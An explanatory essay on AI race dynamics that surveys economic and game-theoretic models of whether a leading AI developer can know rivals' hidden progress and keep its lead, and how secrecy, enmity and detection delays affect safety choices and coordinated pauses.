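# How Well a Leading AI Team Can Know Its Rivals' Performance and Keep a Known Lead

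## The question and the terms it needs

An AI race is a competition to build more capable artificial intelligence in which getting ahead itself brings large gains. The competitors may be companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or countries, mainly the United States and China. Each must decide how fast to move, how long to test a system before using it and how much of its research to publish. Those decisions depend partly on how advanced it believes its rivals are. A team can examine its own systems whenever it likes, but it learns about its rivals' systems mostly from what they choose to release.

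Dafoe (2018) posed this difficulty as a question in *AI Governance*, a research agenda written at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Under the heading of race dynamics, he asked "how confident can a lead team be about the performance of its rivals", and how confident it can be of sustaining "a known lead", "given models of AI innovation". The answers depend on which model is right. If progress comes mostly from computing power, a leader can learn a good deal about its rivals by counting their chips. If it comes from ideas that a few people could have at any time, the chip count is a poor guide and no lead is very secure.

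### An estimate and a forecast

Dafoe's sentence joins two problems. The first is to estimate how capable the rivals' best systems are today, including any they have not shown to anyone. The second is to forecast whether a team that is ahead, and knows by how much, will still be ahead in a year.

Knowing rivals' performance and keeping a lead are separate problems, because a team may know its lead exactly and still lose it. Something close to this happened in 2025 to OpenAI, which was widely known to be ahead but lost its place. In the World Economic Forum's transcript of a Davos panel in January 2026, the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, recalled that a year earlier people had thought Google DeepMind was lagging OpenAI. By the time of the panel, OpenAI had declared a "code red". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that he had always been confident of returning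 to the top of the leaderboards. The example is imperfect, because leaderboards rank released models and neither company could inspect what the other was holding back.

Suppose, in the opposite case, that a company is eight months ahead and its nearest rival has just wasted a large training run and tells no one. From outside, the rival's silence looks the same as the silence before a major release. The leader might stay in front for years while believing every month that it was about to fall behind, and might needlessly cut its safety testing short each time.

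The forecast Dafoe describes is also easier than the one a real team faces, because he assumes the team knows its lead. If a team has only a rough estimate of its lead, any error in that estimate carries over into its forecast.

### Leader, frontier, gap and lead

The *leader* is the team whose best AI system, released or not, is the most capable at a given time. A *follower* is any team behind it. The answer depends on whether "team" means a company or a country, because one American company can overtake another without changing how the United States compares with China.

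The *frontier* is the highest capability that any team has reached, and the *public frontier* is the best released model. The *capability gap* is the difference between two teams' systems on some scale of performance at one moment. The economic model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes these terms exact by assuming that capability is a single number. Its two firms have capabilities A₁ and A₂, so the frontier is the larger of the two and the gap is |A₁ − A₂|. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between zero (pausing) and one (full speed).

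One number cannot fully describe a real system's performance. In the introduction to the Davos recording, Benjamin Larsen, who works on AI safety at the World Economic Forum, described current AI as "jagged", excellent at some tasks and weak at others. If two jagged systems are each ahead on some tasks, which one leads depends on which tasks the person comparing them cares about.

The *lead* is a length of time: how long after the leader a follower reaches the same level of capability. If the leader first reaches level *c* at time t_L(c) and the follower at time t_F(c), then

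lead at *c* = t_F(c) − t_L(c).

Nobody can calculate this difference until the follower has reached the leader's level. So "we are eight months ahead" can be a statement about the past, that the leader had eight months ago what the follower has now, or a forecast that the follower will need another eight months to get where the leader is now. The two agree only while progress is steady. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI's Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026) reports Hassabis's remark that Chinese technology was just months behind American technology, but the remark does not make clear which of the two he meant.

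Even the historical figure is hard to establish, because of the *release lag*, the time between a team having a capability internally and outsiders being able to use or test it. Suppose the leader released a model in January and a follower released its equal in September, eight months later. The leader had the capability two months before its release and the follower had it five months before. The real lead was then 8 + 2 − 5 = 5 months. In general,

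lead = difference in release dates + leader's release lag − follower's release lag.

The leader knows its own release lag, but the follower's lag is *private information*, something a team knows about its own progress and its rivals do not. If the leader knows only that the follower's lag was between zero and ten months, its lead in this example could have been anything from ten months to nothing.

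### Months against capability

A capability gap and a lead in months are different measures, though people often treat them as the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, they are equivalent when both firms race, because top speed never changes. At speed one, a gap of six units takes six units of time to cross. Once progress speeds up, the same gap takes less time to cross.

If the leader is at 112 points on some capability scale, the follower is at 100, and both gain 2 points a month, the follower needs six months to reach 112. If both double their speed, the gap stays at 12 points, but the follower reaches 112 in three months. If both double their speed again, it takes six weeks. The lead in time has then shrunk by three quarters, although the gap in points is unchanged. To keep a six-month lead at 8 points a month, the leader would need a gap of 48 points.

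The example assumes that both teams speed up together, but they may not. If AI systems accelerate the research that produces their successors, a process called *research feedback*, the team with the best systems may accelerate first and widen the gap. Such feedback may already have begun. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

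The better measure depends on the purpose. Measuring a lead in months has a technical advantage, because the result depends only on when each team passed the same mark. Points on a capability scale are a convention, so stretching the top of the scale could turn a constant gap into a growing one even if the systems stayed the same. Months are also the natural unit for a leader who wants time to test its systems. But a general or a cyber-defence agency may care more about what one side's systems can do today that the other's cannot, and when progress is very fast, a six-week lead might mean a large difference in capability.

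If both teams in the example instead halved their original speed to 1 point a month, the same 12-point gap would equal a one-year lead.

### What depends on the answers

An AI team's lead is roughly the time it can spend on safety before a rival catches up. Dafoe's agenda opens with a laboratory that expects, after a big push, to reach superhuman capabilities in strategically important fields within 6 to 24 months. Whether such a laboratory can risk a pause for testing depends on how far behind the next one is and on how well it knows the gap. A team certain of a four-month lead can test for nearly four months. If a team's best guess is eight months but it cannot rule out one month, it can test for only one month if it will accept no risk of losing first place. Better knowledge of rivals can therefore allow more time for testing than a bigger lead.

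Dafoe asked whether races grow more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks. He thought this plausible, but in a footnote he cited a 2004 model by Johannes Hörner in which competition is fiercest when the racers are far apart. The idea that a smaller lead is more dangerous has nevertheless become a common premise of policy. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes extending the American lead over China, partly to "buy more time to manage risks".

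The value of secrecy depends on the same facts. Dafoe reasoned that if close races are the risky ones, leaders should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading, and he asked whether a team could keep its lead by closing off its research. The answer depends on *spillover*, knowledge gained by one team that helps another without the first team's agreement. If a follower would have found a method by itself in three months, hiding it delays the follower by three months at most. Anthropic, setting out two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028, argued that the main task for democracies is to avoid squandering their advantage by making it easier for China to catch up. That advice is sound only if much of China's speed depends on American choices, such as those about chips. Amodei has also conceded that a leading company speeds up others, writing in his November 2026 essay *We Must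 Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

When every team keeps its research secret and delays its releases, each may protect its lead a little better, but none can tell how large that lead is.

### Promises of restraint

The third thing at stake is whether anyone can trust a rival's promise to slow down. In an interview at Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens its analysis with that exchange. On the panel with Amodei, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good for society but "would require some coordination". Amodei would also have liked more time, but according to the World Economic Forum transcript he thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" with geopolitical adversaries building the same technology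 at a similar pace. He added that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work it out.

By September, Amodei (2026) had proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would first give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei defined pacing as taking adequate time to align and safeguard models and letting outsiders confirm the result, not as halting development.

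In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had already called for the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. Hassabis said of Amodei's plan that the "direction is correct" but that the details needed refining, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). In November, however, Amodei still called pausing altogether infeasible and undesirable. On 6 December he said that the United States should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He rated the chance of China joining as "very low" but added that "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026).

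The numbers in these statements show why the leaders ask for agreements. Amodei thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. If China is only months behind, the American lead is too short to give any American company that much time.

Knowledge about rivals matters more in some races than in others. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the labs as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by pressing on whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both stop. In a true prisoner's dilemma, learning that a rival has slowed down doesn't change a lab's best choice. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms face this kind of incentive only when the risk of disaster is low relative to the profits from going further. When the risk is high,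 each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. Each firm's choice then depends on what it can observe about its rival, and restraint is harder to sustain when hidden progress takes longer to come to light.

Amodei also held that coordinated pacing can work without taking away companies' commercial advantage or the United States' lead. This is right if all teams slow in proportion, and the lead in months then grows. But in the pacing equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a leader that has run far enough ahead of safety research waits while the follower races until it draws level. A leader that agrees to restraint therefore needs to know which of these arrangements it is joining.

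### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers use formal models of races to work out what rational teams would do under stated assumptions about costs, rewards and information. Depending on those assumptions, a lead tends to last or to vanish, including by *leapfrogging*, in which a follower passes the leader without first catching up step by step. The models cannot show which assumptions hold in the AI industry. Laboratory experiments test whether people in simplified races behave as the models predict, but a student playing for small sums is a weak proxy for a company or a government.

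The most direct evidence for the estimate is the measured gap between released models. Such measurements can date when each team's public systems reached the same level of performance, but they miss any systems a team has not released. Researchers try to infer what is missing from evidence such as a company's later disclosures about when it had a system working. One well-documented case can show how long a past release lag was, but it cannot establish a rival's current lag.

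Evidence on the forecast comes from studies of how knowledge spreads between teams through publications, departing staff or *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it copies part of the other's ability. These studies can show how quickly and by what routes followers have caught up in the past. Projections of what would happen to a lead if AI took over much of AI research depend heavily on assumptions about a process that has only just begun.

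We can test whether leaders' confidence in their judgements about rivals was justified, in AI and in earlier technology races, by comparing what they believed at the time with what later turned out to be true. There are few such cases, and the best documented involve nuclear weapons and missiles, where a rival's progress left different traces from those of a model on a company's servers.

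## Economic models of whether a leader stays ahead

Long before there was an AI industry, economists were studying whether a known lead lasts. They usually studied patent races, in which companies pay for research, the first to make a discovery wins the patent, and the losers get little or nothing. In the models described here, each company can see how far its rival has got, at worst after a short delay. The models are therefore relevant to the forecast in Dafoe's question, whether a leader will stay ahead, but leave out most of the problem of estimating rivals' performance. The teams are companies unless countries are named.

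### Why a tiny lead can end a race

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues studied when a company with a very small head start can drive its rival out of the race. In their simplest case, two companies have the same technology, and each month each company either does research at a fixed cost or quits for good. A company's chance of making the discovery in the coming month depends only on how many months of research it has already done. Early on, that chance is too small to justify the cost of a single month's research, so research is profitable only if the company continues it.

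Two financial conditions matter: a company working alone would expect a profit, but if two started together and both stayed to the end, each would expect a loss.

Suppose company A starts a week before company B. As long as A keeps going, B can never have more experience than A. A is therefore the first to have enough experience to break even by staying to the end, even against an active rival. From then on A will not quit, so B, which has less experience, would lose money by staying and has to leave. Both companies can foresee this. A has no reason to quit earlier, since it only has to wait for B to leave, and B has no reason to spend money on a race it will have to abandon, so B drops out on the first day. Economists call this ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity.

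Discovery is partly luck, and a week's experience hardly changes the odds, so B's chance of winning is nearly as good as A's. B still gives up, because a nearly even chance at the prize does not cover the cost of the whole race. An even chance would not cover A's cost either, but A stays in because it knows it can outlast B. If the prize were big enough for both companies to profit, B would stay in and the argument would fail.

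### How a follower gets past

The argument also fails if B can leapfrog A, by which Fudenberg and colleagues mean overtaking A in accumulated progress, not just getting lucky at the end. This can happen when research has stages, such as when a company must make a preliminary invention before it can start on the final product. A has more experience with the first stage, but B may still finish it first and take the lead, and A may then quit. Depending on the costs and the odds, B may give up at the start, compete until a certain date, or stay in unless A finishes the first stage early enough.

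Leapfrogging can also happen without luck in research, if each company sees its rival's progress late. In this version, a company takes zero, one or two steps each period, and two steps cost more than twice as much as one. It knows where its rival stood at the end of the last period but not what the rival is doing now. A follower two or more steps behind quits, because even a double step would leave it behind when the leader next saw its progress. A follower one step behind can draw level if the leader is moving slowly.

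In an example race, the prize is worth 100, a single step costs 10 and a double step costs 30. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If the leader were sure to take a single step, the follower would pay 30 for a double step, tie, and have an even chance of the prize, worth 50. If the leader were sure to take a double step, the follower would quit, and the leader would have paid for a double step when a single step was enough. Both sides therefore have to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its own plan, the leader takes the single step 60% of the time, while the follower quits 60% of the time and takes the double step the other 40%. The follower draws level in 24% of such races and wins half of those.

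Halving the delay in seeing a rival's progress also halves the largest gap at which the follower still competes. With no delay, the follower gives up however small the gap. In this model, a safe gap is roughly the ground a follower can gain before the leader notices. By this reasoning, if AI companies can conceal several months of progress, a lead of a few weeks is not safe, even for a company that would be unbeatable with no delay. A larger prize weakens the leader's position because a follower one step behind then keeps competing over more of the race.

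### Who works harder

Real rivals differ in more than their starting positions. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) lets two players differ in how much they value the prize, how much they discount the future and how efficiently they make progress. The players take turns, and each pays for as much progress as it wants. Usually the eventual winner behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Vickers's doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985), gives the full account. Some pairs of positions are a "safety zone" for one player, where the other does nothing because any reasonable effort would fail. Others are a "trigger zone", where whichever player moves first advances far enough to reach its own safety zone. A player that wants the prize enough can be in its safety zone even if it is further from the finish than its rival.

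Vickers also studied a race in which one player wants only to stop the other from winning. That player can hold off a challenger who is nearer the finish, more efficient and keener to win, without ever finishing the race, because it only has to be able to finish first if the challenger tries. A government that cared mainly about denying a rival country a decisive AI advantage would be in a similar position.

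These results assume that effort reliably produces progress. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) added luck to the model. Followers then no longer gave up completely, but leaders worked harder than followers, and both worked harder as the gap closed. Leaders worked harder because their next success would bring them close to a secure win, whereas a follower's next success might only draw it level, with a hard fight still to come.

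In a version from Vickers's thesis, the prize goes to the first player to get a set number of stages ahead, as in a tug-of-war. When one player is a stage ahead, it works as hard as it did when the two were level, while its rival works half as hard. When the lead is two stages, the leader works half as hard as when level, and the follower an eighth as hard. Although both players work less as the lead grows from one stage to two, the leader's chance of completing the next stage first rises from 2/3 to 4/5.

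Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, thought this pattern was at odds with how companies often behave. He cited several studies of research spending in which the company behind tried to catch up. He also blamed a convenient assumption in the earlier models: within each stage, past work has no effect on a company's chance of success today. In his model the chance of making the discovery at any moment is

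h = λu + γz^ψ,

where u is current effort, z is accumulated knowledge, λ and γ set how much each of them counts, and ψ sets how quickly the value of knowledge grows. If γ is zero, the past is irrelevant. If γ is positive, a company with a lot of knowledge can ease off, because its earlier work may still produce the discovery. The follower then ends up working harder than the leader, although it may work less at first if knowledge becomes more productive as it builds up.

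The same change, adding accumulated knowledge, reverses the result in a race with many successive innovations. In *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023), a leader without accumulated knowledge works harder as its lead grows, to avoid having to compete later, while a leader with accumulated knowledge eases off and followers catch up.

*A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner 2004), which Dafoe cited, removes the finish line from the race. Two firms keep innovating, and what matters is how many more innovations one has made than the other. A firm that is far enough ahead may invest heavily to put its rival out of reach for a long time, and a firm that is behind may invest heavily to prevent that. Competition therefore need not be fiercest when the firms are level, and a large lead may not let the leader slow down.

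Followers can also change how they work. In Andrews's *Two Ways to the Top*, a follower that is far behind switches to a riskier method, and a single success can carry it past the leader. When the risky method becomes cheaper, followers try harder if the gap is large but less hard if it is small, because falling far behind now hurts them less.

### One breakthrough against two

A small example illustrates how much these disagreements matter. The leader needs one more breakthrough to win and the follower needs two. Breakthroughs arrive at random, and a team's chance of making the next one equals its share of the two teams' combined pace.

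If both teams work at the same pace, the follower must win two even contests in a row, so its chance of winning the race is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If it works at 1.5 times the leader's pace, its chance of making each breakthrough first is 1.5/2.5, or 0.6, and its chance of winning the race is 0.36. To have an even chance, it would need to work about 2.4 times as fast as the leader.

Vickers solved the same race with both players choosing how hard to work. The follower works about two-thirds as hard as the leader, so the leader makes the next breakthrough, and wins, with probability 0.60. If the follower makes it instead, the two are level and each has an even chance, so the leader wins about 80% of the time overall. If the follower needs three breakthroughs rather than two, both cut their effort sharply, the follower more than the leader. Vickers's effort levels then imply that the leader wins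 about 94% of the time.

So the leader's chance is 80% if the follower is discouraged, 75% if it keeps pace and 64% if it works 50% harder than the leader. The leader is the favourite in all three cases but still has at least a 20% chance of losing.

The finishing line matters more. If both teams work at the same pace and the leader is one breakthrough ahead, the follower's chance of winning is 25% when the leader needs one more breakthrough, about 38% when it needs five, and about 44% when it needs twenty. With no finishing line, a follower that keeps pace is certain to draw level eventually, although it may take a very long time. Even a follower that permanently works at two-thirds of the leader's pace has a two-in-three chance of ever drawing level if it starts one breakthrough behind, and about a 30% chance if it starts three behind.

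### Which assumptions fit AI

AI development has no single finishing line. Companies earn money from each model they release, and having the best model this year does not stop a rival from selling a better one next year. The patent race is therefore a poor fit, and Hörner's endless race is a better one. But if the first team to reach some capability gained a decisive advantage, for instance because research feedback let it pull away, that capability would act as a finishing line and patent-race models would become relevant again.

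A follower also has less reason to give up when profits continue. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm's profit at every moment rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, and that development costs nothing, so a firm that is far behind still gains from every advance. The gap between racing firms stays constant in their model because both firms are given the same top speed, so it is not evidence that real leads last.

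A series of innovations can favour either the leader or the follower, depending on how companies compete for customers. In the last part of his thesis, Vickers modelled two firms bidding for one improved technology after another. Intense competition for customers tended to make the leader more and more dominant, while milder competition could lead the firms to overtake each other repeatedly. When firms compete fiercely on price, two with equal products make almost no profit, so a follower gains little by catching up, while the leader would lose a great deal. An AI price war could therefore make the leading company more secure, at least if its rivals have to justify their spending with profits.

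AI companies have to pay for chips, electricity and staff, so their cost of effort is not zero. But high costs alone do not make a follower quit. In the 1983 model, the follower quits because the market cannot support two companies to the end. A company that expects room for several profitable AI developers, or a government that will pay to avoid depending on another country, does not have that reason to stop.

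Past progress clearly counts in AI because a company keeps its code, its data and what its staff learned from earlier training runs. Economic models with memory therefore fit AI better than models without it. It is less clear that leaders will ease off as a result. *Innovate to Lead or Innovate to Prevail* (Piazza and Zheng, 2019) studied companies that led ten research-intensive industries at some time between 1962 and 2018. Once a leader had more than half the market, or had been in front for at least ten years, its research effort fell as its advantage grew. Both conditions are signs of a settled industry, and OpenAI lost its lead long before reaching ten years.

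The models differ most in their assumptions about spillover, or how much a company learns from its rival's research. In the 1983 race, it learns nothing. In standard growth models, a new product reveals everything needed to compete for the next one, so each round starts level. Piazza and Zheng argue that this is too generous to followers. James Watt's patent on the separate condenser kept other inventors' improved steam engines off the market for decades. In their own model, a follower one step behind can innovate as cheaply as the leader, but a follower two steps behind finds it too expensive and stops. Leaders therefore push to get two steps ahead and then rest. AI probably falls between no spillover and full spillover, since a rival can study a released model but doesn't get the leader's code or training data. The more a rival can learn from released models, the less a two-step gap will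 protect the leader.

### Steps are not months

None of these models can measure a company's lead. They assume a gap and predict how the race will develop from there. Even with the gap given, small changes in a model's parameters can turn a prediction of lasting competition into one of entrenched leadership. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2008) noted this sensitivity in *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races*, and it is one reason they tested such races in the laboratory.

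The models also measure distance in steps, stages or breakthroughs, and nobody knows how many separate two AI companies or how many are still to come. As with a gap in points, a gap of one breakthrough could be a lead of six months or three weeks, depending on how fast breakthroughs come. In the example above, a follower moving at the leader's pace has a 1/4 chance of winning in both cases.

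## Models of races in which rivals' progress is hidden

Suppose a leading AI company has a single rival working towards the same capability. The rival has a constant *hazard* of success of 0.1 a month, meaning roughly a 10% chance of succeeding each month if it has not already done so. Six months pass without news. If the rival would keep any success secret, its silence carries no information, and the chance that it has succeeded by then is 1 − e^(−0.6), or 45%.

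Now suppose a rival that succeeds announces it half the time. Out of 1,000 such rivals, about 550 would not have succeeded yet, 225 would have announced a success and 225 would be hiding one. The leader has heard nothing, so its rival is one of the 775 that have announced nothing, and the chance that it has succeeded is 225/775, or 29%.

A rival's silence becomes less reassuring the longer it lasts. After a year, the two figures are 70% and 54%. Each quiet month is weak evidence that the rival has not yet succeeded, but this is outweighed by the extra month in which it could have succeeded.

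Both calculations assume that the leader knows the hazard. If the hazard could be anything from 0.05 to 0.2 a month, the 45% becomes 26% to 70%. When the rival hides every success, the leader learns nothing about the hazard from the rival's silence, however long it lasts.

### Rivals that choose when to reveal

Real rivals make progress in steps and decide when to show it. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models two companies in this position. Each company's invention improves at random times and by random amounts, and the other company cannot see these improvements. Staying in the race costs money. Either company can end the race at any time by patenting its invention, which leaves its rival worse off than if the rival had patented first. During the race, a company learns only that its rival has not yet filed a patent.

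In the equilibrium they describe, each company files as soon as its invention is worth more than a certain threshold. A company's belief about its silent rival is then

Pr(rival's invention is worth at most *y*) = F(t, y) / F(t, z(t)),

where F(t, y) is the chance that a company would have got no further than *y* by time *t*, and z(t) is the threshold for filing. In other words, the company starts from everything the rival could have achieved by now and rules out anything good enough that the rival would have filed.

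Suppose, for example, that breakthroughs arrive once every two months on average, and that a rival reveals its work when it has three. If the rival has revealed nothing after two months, there is a 20% chance that it already has two breakthroughs. After six months of silence the chance is 53%, and after a year it is 72%. A silent rival can have at most two breakthroughs, but the longer it stays silent, the more likely it is to have both. As time passes, companies in the model therefore grow more afraid of being beaten and lower the threshold at which they reveal their work, settling for less valuable inventions.

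The ceiling is useful to a leading AI team if its rival earns money mainly by releasing models, because such a rival has a reason not to hide a large advance. It is much less useful if the rival gains more from using its models privately, for instance to speed up its own research, or if a government keeps the work secret.

Hopenhayn and Squintani compared this race with one in which the companies can see each other's progress. Races with visible progress end sooner and, in the case of patents, produce less valuable inventions. Each company files early because it expects the other to do so, which gives the other more reason to file early too. When progress is secret, neither company knows whether the other is close enough to be a threat. If AI companies behave the same way, knowing more about their rivals might lead them to release models earlier.

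The rule for interpreting silence works only because both companies know how fast progress usually is. Hopenhayn and Squintani justify this assumption by noting that companies often keep results secret while their laboratory sizes and budgets are public. For AI companies, spending and staff numbers are at best a rough guide to the speed of progress.

### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams, which could be companies or countries, racing to build the first very powerful AI. As in the patent race, a team risks losing, but here it also risks winning with an unsafe system. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster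 for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0. A team gets 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the team's *enmity* towards its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on its margin Δ over the next team. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to the follower. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. The follower would rather lose as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which works out as s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses

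s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is at least e.

With an enmity of 1 and a margin of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Lowering the enmity to 0.5 at the same margin raises the leader's safety to 0.4.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses this relationship to study a pledge by AI developers to give away part of any enormous profits. In its version of the model, the pledge has the same effect on safety as lower enmity. If every company pledged half the prize to causes it valued as highly as its own profits, enmity would halve and a given margin would allow twice as much safety. Such a pledge is useful because a leader can rarely widen its margin at will.

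Armstrong and colleagues compared this case of public information with two others. Under private information, each team knows only its own capability. Under no information, it does not know even that. Capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, so a high μ means that differences in capability matter more than anything a team can gain by neglecting safety. For two teams with an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

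| Importance of capability (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

When μ is high, public information is more dangerous than private information because close races are more common than races in which every team is weak. Under private information, a team knows only its own capability. It cuts safety if it is weak, but not if it is strong, because a strong team expects to win anyway. A weak team can win only if its rivals are weak too, which is unlikely. Under public information, even a very strong leader cuts safety if the next team is close behind.

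The result depends on enmity. When enmity is 0.5 and μ is 1, the chance of disaster is 42% under public information and 56% under private information, so openness is safer. If μ rises to 4 at the same enmity, the chances fall to 12% and 5%, and secrecy is safer again.

The no-information condition is the safest throughout, but it requires teams not to know their own abilities. Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that AI researchers were close to this position because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. That argument is weaker for companies that now train one model after another and can see what their resources achieve, so the relevant comparison for them is between private and public information.

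### When small advantages are decisive

In this model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed that assumption. Their racers are two states developing a dangerous military technology, and luck also affects who wins. If a state's performance *k* is its capability minus its safety, state *i* beats state *j* with probability

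e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ)),

where *m* measures how decisive an advantage is. When *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. When *m* is 1, a performance advantage of 0.1 raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 52%. The same advantage gives a 65% chance when *m* is 6 and a 95% chance when *m* is 30. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

The effect of revealing capabilities depends on how close the states are. If they are far apart, both can relax, because the follower is unlikely to win. If they are close, both cut safety. Revealing capabilities does more harm than good only when small advantages are decisive enough. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, with high enmity (0.9) and μ at 1.44, public information is more dangerous than private information when *m* is above 6, and less dangerous when *m* is below 6.

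The reversal happens because close rivals respond most strongly to an increase in the role of luck. Two states that know they are level also know that a small sacrifice of safety could decide the race. When luck matters more, that sacrifice raises a state's chance of winning by much less, so both quickly become more careful. States that cannot see each other's progress expect a larger gap on average, so a small increase in the role of luck hardly changes what they do.

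*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) models two states that can only race or pause, and sets the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15%. In this model, greater uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing rational under more conditions, since neither state can be confident that racing would succeed. When the states are nearly level and do not fear catastrophe enough, both race. When the leader has a good chance of winning and fears catastrophe more, it may pause while the follower races to overtake it.

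Decisiveness can also change during a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it rose during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast accurately how much longer the bomb would take, and it was spending heavily to speed up the work. If AI follows this pattern, comparing capabilities would be safest for rivals early on and would become riskier as the route to a decisive system became clear.

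The paper gives a historical example for each combination of a small or large gap with public or private information. The space race, for instance, represents close rivals who could see each other's progress, and South Africa's secret nuclear programme represents a small gap that others could not see. These cases illustrate the theory but do not test it, because one was chosen for each combination and they differ in much besides information. The example of a large gap with private information, the American missile build-up of the late 1950s, also fits the model awkwardly. The United States greatly overestimated the Soviet Union, but states in the model do not systematically make such errors. They can be uncertain about each other, but their uncertainty matches the true odds.

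The danger grows if the loser can also cause a disaster. In an extension of the model, overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. Each state then bears less of the harm from its own carelessness, so both take less care. When both count equally, enmity is 1, and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, safety is half what it would be if only the winner's counted, unless the race is mild enough for full safety. This version is probably closer to AI, where a company can train or use a dangerous system without being in first place.

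### Seeing a rival stop

A company's safety choices can also depend on whether it expects its rival to respond. In the models above, the teams choose their safety levels once and cannot react. The two 2026 papers by Fudenberg and Koh study races between two firms that can react, though sometimes only after a delay.

In *Racing to Ruin*, both firms develop at the same speed, and each decides only when to stop for good. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk comes from advancing the technology, so it lasts until both firms stop.

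If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race cannot go past a certain level of development, called the ceiling here. Developing a little further raises a firm's profits by some percentage but carries some risk of losing everything. At the ceiling, that risk is at least as large as the percentage gain, even for a firm whose rival has already stopped there. If both firms are still racing when they reach the ceiling, either can stop, knowing that the other will see this and stop too, so neither goes further.

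Fudenberg and Koh then let news that one firm has stopped reach its rival after a random delay averaging 1/ω, where ω is the rate at which news arrives. Until the news arrives, the firm that has stopped loses ground, and its rival's continued development could still cause a disaster. When news is slow enough, neither firm wants to stop first.

In the main example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.25, and the hazard of disaster is 1. The firm discounts future profits at 0.1, so the unit can be thought of as a year. Racing forever is worth about 1.2 years of current profit to each firm, because a disaster will probably come soon. If both firms stopped at once, each would get 10 years' worth. A firm that stopped alone would get 0.7 years' worth if its rival never noticed, but 4.7 if the rival noticed after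 a year on average and then stopped too.

The break-even delay in this example is 15 years. If news takes longer than that on average, racing until disaster and stopping together are both equilibria. If it takes less time, both firms stop in finite time in every equilibrium, unless disaster strikes first. The break-even delay is so long because the example is so dangerous. A hazard of 1 means a 63% chance of disaster within a year. With a hazard of 0.6, the break-even delay is 7 years.

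Even when stopping first is better than racing forever, each firm would prefer its rival to stop first, because the firm that stops later gains a little extra capability before it notices that the other has stopped. Both may therefore go past the ceiling while each waits for the other. The sooner a firm learns that its rival has stopped, the less it gains by waiting. Once this delay is short enough, the average overshoot is at most roughly proportional to it.

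### How faster detection can backfire

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival is rational. *Racing to Ruin* considers a rival that might never stop, whatever the danger, and measures trust by the chance that the rival is rational. With low trust, no firm ever stops, and disaster is certain. With medium trust, rational firms may stop together at once or may race forever. With high trust, stopping first is worthwhile if the rival is otherwise likely to keep racing, which limits the chance that two rational firms race forever.

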